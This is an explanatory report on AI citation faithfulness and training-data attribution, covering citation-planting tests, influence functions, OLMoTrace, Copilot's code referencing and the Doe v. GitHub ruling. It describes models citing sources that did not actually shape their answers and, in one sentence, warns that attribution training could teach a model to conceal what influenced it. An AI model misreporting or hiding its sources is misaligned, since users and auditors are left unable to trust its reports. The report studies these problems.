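Most citations passed these tests, which is an argument for trusting them. In the main planting test, the Qwen model cited the doctored page at most 15% of the time. In the value-substitution test, even the worst model followed the edited passages for 84% of the claims that the researchers could classify. This agrees with earlier evidence that models usually follow a page that contradicts their memory.

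The pass rates are weaker evidence that models use the sources they cite in ordinary retrieval. If a citation doesn't change after experimenters plant a few stray words, that shows only that the words didn't fool the model. A model could recall an answer from its weights, then find a page that properly supports it, and pass the test every time.

The value-substitution test has a different limitation. It shows whether the answer would have changed if the page had given a different date, but not whether it would have changed if the page had been missing. For the 191 claims described above, the answer changed to match the page when the page was wrong, but the model could have given the original answer without the page. The model therefore used the page in the sense that an error on it would have spread to the answer, but the page probably didn't add anything to the original answer.

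Even a low failure rate adds up over a long answer. If each cited claim independently has an 8% chance of coming from the model's memory rather than the cited source, an answer with ten cited claims has a 57% chance of containing at least one from memory, and readers can't tell from the answer which claims those are.

When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could already produce a fact without help, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it could not. Citations for recent or obscure facts, which a model is less likely to know, therefore deserve more trust.

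### Training models to cite what they used

If rewards for correct answers leave citations unchanged, developers can reward citation directly. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned context attribution into a reward. For a statement $r$, a set of cited sentences $E$ and the whole input $C$, the reward is

$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

One training method favors a citation if the model would still make the statement when given only the cited sentences, and would be much less likely to make it without them. The method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average citation score from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. GPT-4o assigned that score by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements, not whether they influenced the model. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the citations became more faithful to the sources the model used.

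In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured whether a piece of outside information, such as a retrieved passage or a user's suggestion, influenced a model's answer. They used this measure in both training and evaluation. They asked the model a question once with the information and four times without it. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once without it, and as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it. They then trained the model to end each answer with a line naming what it had relied on, or "none".

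They scored this line by balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often the model credits information that influenced its answer and how often it leaves out information that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. When the information was a user's suggestion, training raised the scores of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Eleven frontier models without this training scored 0.50 to 0.66. GPT-5.5, for example, credited the user's suggestion in 55% of the cases where it had changed the answer and in 23% of the cases where it hadn't.

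The method also worked on retrieved text, though less well. On passages that other researchers had written to argue for wrong answers, one model's score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, mainly because it stopped crediting passages that had made no difference. With two conflicting sources, the trained models scored 0.75 to 0.82. Results depended on which sources the training covered. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at crediting tool output, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

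*RSAT* (2026), which trained small models to cite cells in tables, supports the view that faithfulness needs its own reward. Without one, one model's faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117, while the quality of its answers hardly changed. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their planting test similarly, by penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows the planted words. They have not tried this, and a model might learn to ignore planted words while still answering from memory.

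A different approach is to train models to follow the passage they are given instead of their memory. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides 99,094 examples for this training, in which software has replaced a name or other detail in a passage. The training could make citations more faithful because answers would depend on the cited page. It could also produce more answers like the 1967 iPhone, because a model that always follows its sources repeats their errors.

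Honest reporting of which sources influenced an answer can conflict with attribution requirements. By the standard of Zhou and colleagues, a model that would have given Shannon's birth date anyway should report that it relied on no source, even if the Wikipedia article was in its context. A publisher with a licensing contract would still want the link. A system could link to a page that supports the claim and state separately whether the page changed the answer.

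Such statements would still need checking. The trained Qwen model was wrong in about one case in six. Zhou and colleagues also warn that developers could use the same training labels to teach a model to conceal what influenced it. For high-stakes uses, they recommend that outside auditors rerun the model without each source.

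## Influence functions: tracing an answer to training data

Rerunning a model without one source takes little compute when the source is a fetched page. For a training document, the equivalent is leave-one-out retraining, which means training a new model on everything else. Most methods of training data attribution are designed to approximate the result of this retraining.

Nobody can run this test on every document behind a large language model. For *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web text. Testing each of C4's 365 million passages would take 365 million training runs, and even one is expensive. Influence functions estimate the results of all those runs from a single trained model. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh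 and Percy Liang brought it to modern machine learning in 2017.

### Deriving the formula

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the derivation in full. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss over $n$ documents as small as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, z_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $z_i$ is a training document, and $L(\theta, z_i)$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts that document. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that come next in the document.

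Deleting a document is an abrupt change, and calculus handles gradual ones better. So the derivation adds a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to one document $z$:

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, z_i) + \epsilon L(\theta, z).$$

The extra term has no effect when $\epsilon = 0$, and when $\epsilon = -1/n$ it cancels the document's share of the average, which amounts to deleting the document.

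At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, so the new weights satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(\theta_\epsilon, z_i) + \epsilon \nabla L(\theta_\epsilon, z) = 0.$$

The symbol $\nabla L$ is the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Differentiating the equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, shows how the weights respond:

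$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(\theta^*, z).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts a push on the weights into a movement. The same push moves the weights much farther in directions where the loss curves gently than in those where it curves sharply.

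What matters to someone tracing an answer is the loss on a query $z'$, meaning a question together with the model's answer. Multiplying the movement of the weights by the query's gradient, and setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, gives the estimated change in that loss when $z$ is gone:

$$L(\theta_{-z}, z') - L(\theta^*, z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

The weights $\theta_{-z}$ are those of the retrained model, and both gradients use the original weights $\theta^*$. The factor $1/n$ is the same for every document and doesn't affect their ranking, so researchers usually drop it:

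$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

The $\top$ turns the first list from a column into a row so that the product is a single number. A positive score means that the document supported the answer, so removing it would make the answer less probable, and a negative score means the opposite.

### A model with one weight

The formula is easy to check on a model small enough to retrain in seconds. Suppose the model has one weight, $\theta$, which estimates a typical value in the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ for each example $z$, training produces the average, $\theta = 4$. The gradient for each example is then $4 - z$, and the second derivative is always 1, so $H = 1$.

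According to the formula, removing the 3 should move the estimate by $(4-3)/4 = 0.25$, to 4.25, which is close to the true average of 1, 2 and 10, 4.33. Removing the 10 instead should move the estimate by $(4-10)/4 = -1.5$, to 2.5, but the true average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

The query is a test value of 3. The model's loss on it starts at 0.5, and the gradient of that loss is $4 - 3 = 1$.

| Example removed | Estimate by formula | True estimate | Loss at 3 by formula | True loss at 3 |
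|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.67 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The formula fails badly in the last row. It predicts a loss of −1, which is impossible for a square, while the true loss doesn't change. At $\theta = 4$, lowering the estimate reduces the loss, and the formula extends that slope in a straight line. But the estimate falls from one above the target to one below it, where the loss is the same.

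This failure occurs only when the removed example makes up a large part of the data. With $n$ examples, the true shift in the estimate is $(\theta - z)/(n-1)$ and the formula gives $(\theta - z)/n$, so the difference is negligible for a million ordinary examples. Removing several examples at once brings the problem back. Adding the predicted shifts for removing 1 and 2 to the original estimate gives 5.25, but the true value is 6.5.

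### Making the formula affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 100 million weights, which is small by current standards, that makes $10^{16}$ entries, far too many to compute or invert.

Even the gradients are unwieldy, since each contains one number for every parameter in the model. Researchers shorten them by random projection, which replaces a long list of numbers with a much shorter one while roughly preserving how similar any two lists are. Chang and colleagues kept 65,536 numbers for each passage in C4, and the resulting index took 87 terabytes. Building the index was slow, but they could reuse it for every question. They also divided each gradient by its magnitude, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages tended to rank highest.

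Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of dealing with the Hessian:

- GradSim (gradient similarity) leaves it out. A document scores highly if training on it would push the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the query. This is the cheapest method.
- TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, estimates which directions are common across many gradients and gives them less weight. If every query has the form "X is the capital of Y", much of each gradient reflects that template. Reducing its weight leaves more of what is specific to the particular X and Y.
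- K-FAC tries to approximate the curvature itself. It treats each layer of the network separately and splits the layer's table into one part for its inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table would have a trillion entries and the two parts have two million between them. The split assumes that the two parts are statistically independent.

A refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of the error from that assumption at the cost of another pass through the data.

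Software has made these calculations much more practical. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four high-end graphics processors. Their speed tests show that a very large model fits on this hardware, but they scored only 512 training sequences per run, so they don't show that searching all of the model's training data would take little computation.

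### Which question does the formula answer?

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a neural network, because its loss has many low points and developers stop training early. As a result, $H$ may have no usable inverse. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature so that $H$ can be inverted.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much these departures matter. They compared influence estimates with actual leave-one-out retraining and split the discrepancy into five parts. Most of it came from the following three:

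- Retraining starts from random weights and may end up in a different valley, while the formula describes a small step from the present weights.
- Damping penalises movement away from those weights.
- When training stopped early, a retrained model also changes because it trains for longer, which has nothing to do with the missing document.

The errors from treating curves as straight lines and from solving the equations approximately were usually at least ten times smaller. Influence functions were therefore doing accurate work on a different question. The answer they approximate is the proximal Bregman response function, which describes what happens if one pushes the existing model to lose a document while holding everything else as steady as possible. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) writes it for a set of documents $S$ as the weights that minimise

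$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v=1}^{N} D\big(h_\theta(x_v), h_{\theta_0}(x_v)\big) + \epsilon\sum_{i \in S} L_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2.$$

The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs, where $D$ is the distance between the new and old outputs. The middle term changes the weight given to the documents in $S$. The last term keeps the model's weights near their starting values $\theta_0$, and $\lambda$ is the damping.

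Bae and colleagues argue that this is often the more useful question, and they are probably right for finding mislabelled data. But a publisher wants to know whether the model would have had the answer if the company had never taken the publisher's article, and only retraining addresses that.

Retraining has its own difficulty, which is that two runs on identical data produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of any prediction accordingly:

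$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big].$$

Here $f$ is the model's actual behavior after retraining on the changed data, $\hat f$ is the predicted behavior, and the averages are over the random choices in training. A better method can shrink the first term, but the second comes from randomness in training, which no method can remove. If one article's influence is smaller than the variation between runs, comparing two retrained models will mostly measure chance.

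Even perfectly calculated influence scores have a deeper problem. As with retrieved passages, removing documents one at a time misses their combined effect, so each of the many pages that give Claude Shannon's birth date could score close to zero. As the toy example showed, an auditor cannot find the combined effect by adding up the scores. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on toxic output from a small model, in which deleting the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%.

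### Replaying the training run

One response to these objections, called unrolling, is to follow the training run instead of reasoning from the final model. Training is a long chain of small updates, each of which depends on the documents in its batch, and calculus can trace one document's effect through the whole chain.

MAGIC is the most accurate version. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the data to remove the randomness, then compute the influence function exactly, without assuming that training has reached a minimum. The calculation needs the model's state at every step, and storing all of these would take far too much space. *GUILD* (2026), an imitation learning paper that uses MAGIC, explains that the software saves occasional checkpoints and re-runs training from the nearest one to recover the states in between.

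Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, repeatedly, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the fine-tuning data. MAGIC's predictions of the loss had a correlation of 0.97 with the loss after retraining, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

This method isn't in general use because it requires a lot of computation. Each query needs its own pass back through training, although that one pass covers every possible deletion of training data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to recover the results for many queries together, but Sindlinger and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because they handle many queries poorly. Training must also be "smooth", meaning that small changes to the data have proportionate effects, and many standard training procedures are not. *Optimizing ML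 Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) modifies the training procedure to make it smooth, and applies this approach to models of up to 2 billion parameters. A developer would therefore need to plan for this kind of tracing before training starts, and keep the checkpoints and the exact order of the data.

Versions of unrolling that need less compute lose accuracy as training gets longer. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that most of these methods assume a simple rule for updating the weights, while nearly all modern models use a more elaborate one called AdamW. On GPT-2, a small older model, correcting the mismatch raised the correlation with the true effect from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between a document's appearance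 and the end of training. This is a problem for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns most of its facts.

Tracking influence throughout training reveals changes that a score from the finished model misses. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) measured how far each example moved a model toward its final weights. Literary texts moved it more early in training, and scientific and technical texts moved it more later. Gradients computed at the end may show little of a text's early influence.

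### Early results on large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. They showed that their EK-FAC estimates closely match the Bregman response, a substitute for retraining, but didn't check them against retraining itself. The influential texts changed a lot with model size, and for larger models they tended to be related to the answer more abstractly. All of these models were smaller than the assistant whose answers the researchers wanted to explain, and the researchers cautioned that their conclusions might not apply to it.

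Chang and colleagues extended the search to an entire pretraining corpus and tested 5,415 facts. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and does not use the model. One measure gave a method 1 point if the first passage stating the fact ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, 1/3 if it ranked third, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338.

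The other measure was a passage's effect on the model. The researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's top ten passages raised that probability by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

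The conclusion that stating a fact differs from influencing a model is sound, but this test exaggerates the difference. It measures how much a model that has finished training would still learn from a passage. If the model has already absorbed a fact, it will learn little from another statement of it, even if the first few mattered a lot. Chang and colleagues suggest a similar saturation effect to explain some of their odder results. The test also favors the kind of passage TrackStar selects, because TrackStar picks passages by their gradients at the end of training.

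In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether the pattern differs between facts and reasoning. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For mathematical questions, it appeared there for 7.4% of the smaller model's and none of the larger model's.

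Documents that gave instructions ranked highly for mathematics questions. When a model calculated the slope of a line between two points, the influential documents included a JavaScript function that computes slopes and an exam question about the formula. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed.

Ruis and colleagues used a sample because ranking all the pretraining data for one query would take about as much computation as pretraining itself. The models may therefore have memorised answers from rare documents outside the sample. The researchers think this is unlikely for simple arithmetic, and they found many of the intermediate answers in the sample, where they ranked low.

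### A controlled test

None of this work established that the model had learned a given thing from a given set of documents, so nobody knew what a correct ranking would look like. Sindlinger and colleagues dealt with this in November 2026 by removing documents and retraining. For each fact or grammatical pattern, they:

1. found the training sentences that contained it;
2. trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences;
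3. kept the test questions that the full model got right and the other got wrong, since the missing sentences must have made the difference;
4. checked how many of the ten top-ranked sentences for each question came from the removed set.

The models were GPT-2-style, with training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The best result was for sentences such as "There are few cars", where English allows "few" but not "all". Up to 86% of the top ten training examples contained that pattern. The figure reached 51% for two other patterns and only 30% for reflexives ("The boy hurt himself"). For facts, it was at most 35% with a general collection of texts and 26% with Wikipedia.

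Those last figures are well above chance. A fact might appear in a few dozen of the 5 million sentences that the researchers ranked, so ten sentences chosen at random would almost never include one. Influence functions clearly work for finding relevant text, but they are wrong about two times in three when used to identify the source of a fact.

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest. Plain word search found the reflexives perfectly, which is unsurprising because they depend on a handful of words.

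The headline figures also depend on information that a real investigator might not have. The researchers ranked sentences by how much more they supported the right version than a wrong one, which requires knowing both. For facts, using only the right version gave similar rankings, but for reflexives and words such as "anymore", the comparison with a wrong version was essential.

For the Wikipedia model, the other sentences in the top ten were mostly related to the fact without stating it. Across all the top-ten sentences, 66% named only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. A few expressed the same relation about something else, such as the capital of Germany. About 22% were fragments with no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to the step that divides each gradient by its length,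 because a single name has a large effect in a very short text.

They used one random seed and small models, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. Chang and colleagues compared three model sizes and found that larger models appear to draw more directly on passages that state a fact.

### Can a document influence an answer without stating it?

In the one-weight model, for example, the most helpful training example for a test value of 3 was 1, followed by 2, and then the example identical to the test value. The model's estimate was too high, and the smaller numbers pulled it down more. The true losses after retraining give the same order, so the ranking is not an error in the formula.

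Something similar plausibly happens with facts. The top-ranked passage for the statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. A biography of another Alemayehu ranked highest for the city where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died. A model that has learned which names are Ethiopian can guess Addis Ababa without having read anything about the man. But a sceptic can reasonably answer that the method simply ranked the wrong passages, since one of its top passages for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit was a description of a comics podcast.

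Retraining gives better evidence. The Wikipedia model of Sindlinger and colleagues gave the right answer for about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported. The researchers then removed every sentence they could find that named both parts of a fact, along with many that named only one. The retrained model got 261 of the 660 wrong but still got roughly 400 right. Some sentences surely slipped through the filter, and the questions were multiple choice, which makes guessing easier. Even so, the model's informed guesses came largely from text that did not state the fact.

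The strongest evidence concerns grammar. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside every sentence that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences and trained again. Accuracy fell more for all 15 patterns and all five models than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median difference was 12 percentage points and the largest was 44.

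The effect was also specific to each pattern. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern lowered the score on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those chosen for another lowered it by only 0.3. For the five patterns common enough to allow the comparison, removing indirect evidence lowered the score more than removing the same number of sentences that contained the pattern. Both results are hard to explain unless a model can learn a pattern from text that doesn't contain it.

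This leaves open how much a single document matters. Dai and colleagues removed 2.5% of the training data at a time, and facts may depend more on particular sentences than grammar does. A document can also change the probability of an answer without changing the answer itself. Worledge and colleagues count a document as contributing only if the model would make a different claim without it, and few individual pages about orchestras would meet that definition. The evidence suggests that large groups of documents shape answers they do not contain, while any one document's share is usually tiny and at present too small to measure reliably.

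The distinction between influence and support matters even more when a model reasons. If a model works out the slope of a new line, no training document states the result, so there is no document to cite in support. The answer's only sources are the documents from which the model learned the method.

### Credit, payment and audit

Anyone who wants to credit training data has to decide what the credit is for. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out that writers can build a reputation only if readers see their names attached to their work, whereas some forms of payment need no detailed attribution.

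An influence ranking is a poor basis for the citations shown to readers. A reader who checks a claim about Munich and finds a recording from Amsterdam will conclude that the citation is broken, even if the ranking is right. Searching the training data for matching text would produce a more useful footnote, but it wouldn't show whether that text caused the answer. When an answer comes from knowledge stored in the weights, no current method can both provide a useful footnote and identify its cause.

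If attribution scores determine payment, errors cost someone money. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified sources could lead to unfair compensation. Under the scoring they used, a publisher could also earn more by cutting its articles into short fragments full of names. Paying by leave-one-out scores would be unfair even if the scores were exact. If two newspapers publish the same fact, removing either changes little, so both earn almost nothing, while a paper with an exclusive earns the full amount. Data Shapley, a method that averages a document's contribution over many different training sets, would split the credit between the two papers, but computing it directly takes even more training runs. These problems strengthen the case for paying publishers as a group, which doesn't require scores for individual documents.

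Audits can tolerate more error, since an investigator can follow up a wrong lead and discard it. A ranking that puts a relevant sentence in the top ten narrows a search through millions of documents, such as a search for the origin of some misbehaviour. The investigator should then test the lead by removing the documents and retraining a smaller model. Matlin and colleagues point out that an estimate of which data contributed does not establish why they mattered, and that a readable pattern among the top documents may have nothing to do with the cause. In the toxicity experiment, the document scores had mixed common function words, stray words in harmless text and toxic passages. Researchers could intervene in training successfully only after they separated these, and the intervention cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

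Access is the harder problem for an outside auditor, because computing any of these scores requires the model's weights and training data, and commercial developers don't disclose the data. A developer can hand over a retrieval trace as a file, but to offer something comparable for training, it would have to build an index of gradients, keep it for as long as the model is in use, and run the auditor's queries on it. The auditor would still have to trust that the index covered all the training data.

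## Matching outputs against stored text

A developer can credit some of a model's sources without influence functions or access to the model's weights. In output matching, separate software searches a stored body of text for passages that match what the model wrote. A company can add this search to a finished product, and the model still generates its answers from what it learned in training. If matching is enough to meet an attribution requirement, the requirement gives the company no reason to switch to retrieval.

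The best-known commercial example is in GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Microsoft owns GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, whose creators publish the code for others to reuse.

### Why copied code needs credit

Most open-source licences set conditions, and one of the most common is attribution. Anyone who copies or adapts the code must include the licence, the author's name and the copyright notice, as Judge Eric Miller explained in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). Creative Commons licences have a similar condition. A language model is more likely to trigger an attribution condition with code than with factual answers, since copyright can protect 20 lines of someone's program.

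Copilot's model learned from billions of lines of public code and sometimes reproduces them. In July 2021, days after the first preview, a programmer showed Copilot reproducing a famous square-root routine from the video game Quake III, including its comments. Copilot then added a licence notice with the wrong licence and copyright holder. A model that can reproduce code may not correctly identify whose it is, so the credit has to come from another source.

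### How Copilot checks a suggestion

GitHub calls its matching feature code referencing. According to GitHub, the software combines a suggestion with some of the surrounding code in the programmer's file and compares the result with an index of the public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. It ignores differences in spacing and looks for matches of about 150 characters, roughly three or four lines. Because the surrounding code is included, part of a match can be text the programmer had already typed.

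Copilot discards a matching suggestion if the user or their employer has chosen to block matches. Otherwise the suggestion appears as normal, and once the user accepts it, a log in the editor lists the matching files, with links and any licences GitHub found. In Copilot's chat, a line below the answer leads to the same information.

GitHub says less than 1% of suggestions are matches. A programmer who sees 200 suggestions a day would therefore see at most about two matches, and the other suggestions would come without a source.

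The log helps programmers comply with the licence, but they still have to open the log, read the licence and copy the notice into their own project. A cautious employer may prefer to block matching suggestions, which removes both the copied code and the need for credit. This also complies with the licence, but nobody learns anything about the model from the blocked suggestions.

Amazon has a similar tool, the reference tracker, which it announced in June 2022 with CodeWhisperer, its rival to Copilot, and later moved into Amazon Q Developer. It flags suggestions that resemble open-source code in the training data, names the repository and licence, and lets users turn them off. Comparing with training data is better for tracing a source, because the model was at least trained on that code. GitHub's index covers public repositories as of its last update, so it can include projects published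 after training ended.

### Doe v. GitHub

In November 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot. Their main surviving claim was under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. The section forbids removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. The programmers alleged that Copilot reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" and left that information out. The DMCA allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

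The two sides argued for years about whether section 1202(b) applies only to identical copies. In January 2024 the trial judge, Jon Tigar, held that it does. He dismissed the programmers' claim because they had acknowledged that Copilot more often modifies code than repeats it exactly, according to Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024). He also dismissed their revised claim because they had not found a "single example" of an identical copy, as Law360 reported in *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. In September 2024 he let them appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, before the rest of the case was over, according to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

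STM, an international association of academic publishers, joined authors' and news groups in a brief arguing that the identical-copy rule had no basis in the statute's wording and conflicted with copyright treaties. They also have a practical point, since text and code are easy to alter. One of the programmers' examples matched the original except for a few cosmetic changes, and it is hard to see why renaming a variable should affect whether an author deserves credit.

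Bersh (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, defended the rule for language models, arguing that limiting liability to exact matches would confine it to cases in which the removal is "both clear and technically avoidable". Copilot's filter supports the claim that the removal is technically avoidable in these cases, because a company that can search for long matches can also block or credit them. No comparable filter exists for code that merely resembles someone's work.

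The Ninth Circuit ruled for the companies on 16 September 2026, but on a somewhat different ground. Miller wrote for the court that Copilot creates a new work that never contained the information, rather than removing the information from a copy of an existing work. This test depends on how the notice came to be missing, not on how closely the output resembles the original. Similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice, according to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting GitHub.

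The programmers also had an "input" theory of liability, but the court held that they had forfeited it and did not consider it. A future plaintiff could still try to prove that a company stripped copyright notices from its training data, though the company would hold the evidence. CCIA's headline therefore goes too far in crediting the court with saving AI training.

The day after the ruling, Anthropic cited it against music publishers who are suing over song lyrics, in a dispute that had a hearing set for 21 October, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Joe Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief, welcomed the decision as a big win for internet users and programmers.

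The programmers still have two breach-of-contract claims, which Judge Tigar allowed to continue and which were not part of the appeal. These claims are closer to the attribution duty because they rest on the licences. If they succeed, a court may have to decide whether a link in a log is enough credit. For now, an AI company in the western United States that omits a notice faces much less legal risk under the DMCA, so it has less legal reason to build a matching tool.

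### Did the lawsuit prompt the feature?

GitHub had the idea of tracking matches before the lawsuit. In 2021, when Copilot was still a preview, GitHub wrote that it was building an "origin tracker" to detect code repeated from the training set. By June 2022 it offered the filter that blocks matches, and Amazon had announced its own tracker. GitHub announced code referencing on 1 November 2022, two days before the programmers sued.

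The threat of a lawsuit may have affected the timing. Matthew Butterick, one of the programmers' lawyers, had said publicly in October 2022 that he was investigating Copilot, so GitHub knew a case was likely when it made its announcement. The feature reached its first users in 2023, while the case was under way.

The licences are a much more plausible cause. Without an attribution condition, a programmer would have little use for a list of licences. The two companies built much the same feature within about a year of each other because their customers had the same legal worry. This is better evidence that a duty changed an AI product than anything in the news licensing deals. But both companies only added a search after the model writes its code, without changing how it writes, which counts against the idea that such duties favour retrieval.

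### How OLMoTrace searches a whole training set

Copilot's matching covers only code. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in April 2025, matches ordinary answers against all of the model's training data. Ai2 is a non-profit that publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. For the largest OLMo model at the time, that data came to about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

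The tool relies on an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Looking up a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the remaining list, so about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. When a user asks for a trace, the software does the following:

1. It goes through the answer, and from each starting point finds the longest run of words that appears verbatim somewhere in the training data. A run may not continue past the end of a sentence, and the software drops any run that sits inside a longer one.
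2. It keeps the runs that are long and unusual, and discards the rest.
3. For each run it keeps, it fetches up to ten training documents that contain it.
4. It ranks these documents with BM25, the word-based search method, by how many words they share with the whole question and answer.
5. It highlights the runs in the answer. The user can click on one to read the matching documents in context.

The second step matters most for the quality of the results, since nearly every short phrase in English appears somewhere in 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace scores each run of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ by

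$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i),$$

where $p(t_i)$ is how common a token is in the training data. Every extra token makes the product smaller, and a rare token makes it much smaller, so a low score means that a run is long, contains unusual words, or both. The software keeps the lowest-scoring runs, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. An answer of 460 tokens would have at most 23.

A trace takes about four and a half seconds on average, and OLMoTrace, unlike an influence function, never has to run the model.

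Matching a model's outputs against its training data requires access to that data, which most commercial developers keep secret. It doesn't require the model's weights. Hohensinner and colleagues argue that researchers can investigate where a model stores its knowledge only if the developer discloses both the weights and the training data. Without the training data, an outsider could build an index of public web pages and search that, but a match would show only that the words exist on the web, not that the model was trained on them.

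A closed developer could also run the search itself and show users only the results. This would help readers, but as with a company's own retrieval trace, outsiders would have to trust that the index was complete. Showing passages from the training data might give publishers evidence for a lawsuit. GitHub largely avoids both problems because it indexes code that is already public.

### A test with invented documents

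It is hard to check whether a tool like OLMoTrace finds the right document, because a real fact usually appears in many. In *DataDignity* (2026), the Microsoft researchers Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier avoided this problem by having language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist. They then trained nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and several rewritten versions of each, so any model that knew the invented facts must have learned them from those texts.

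The researchers asked the model five short questions about each article and gave each answer to every attribution method. Each method ranked the articles by how likely they were to support the answer, and succeeded if its top ten included a correct article or a rewritten version with the same facts. The collection also included "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, names and much of its wording but delete or change the facts that answer the questions. These made the task harder because a method that relies on resemblance alone would rank them highly.

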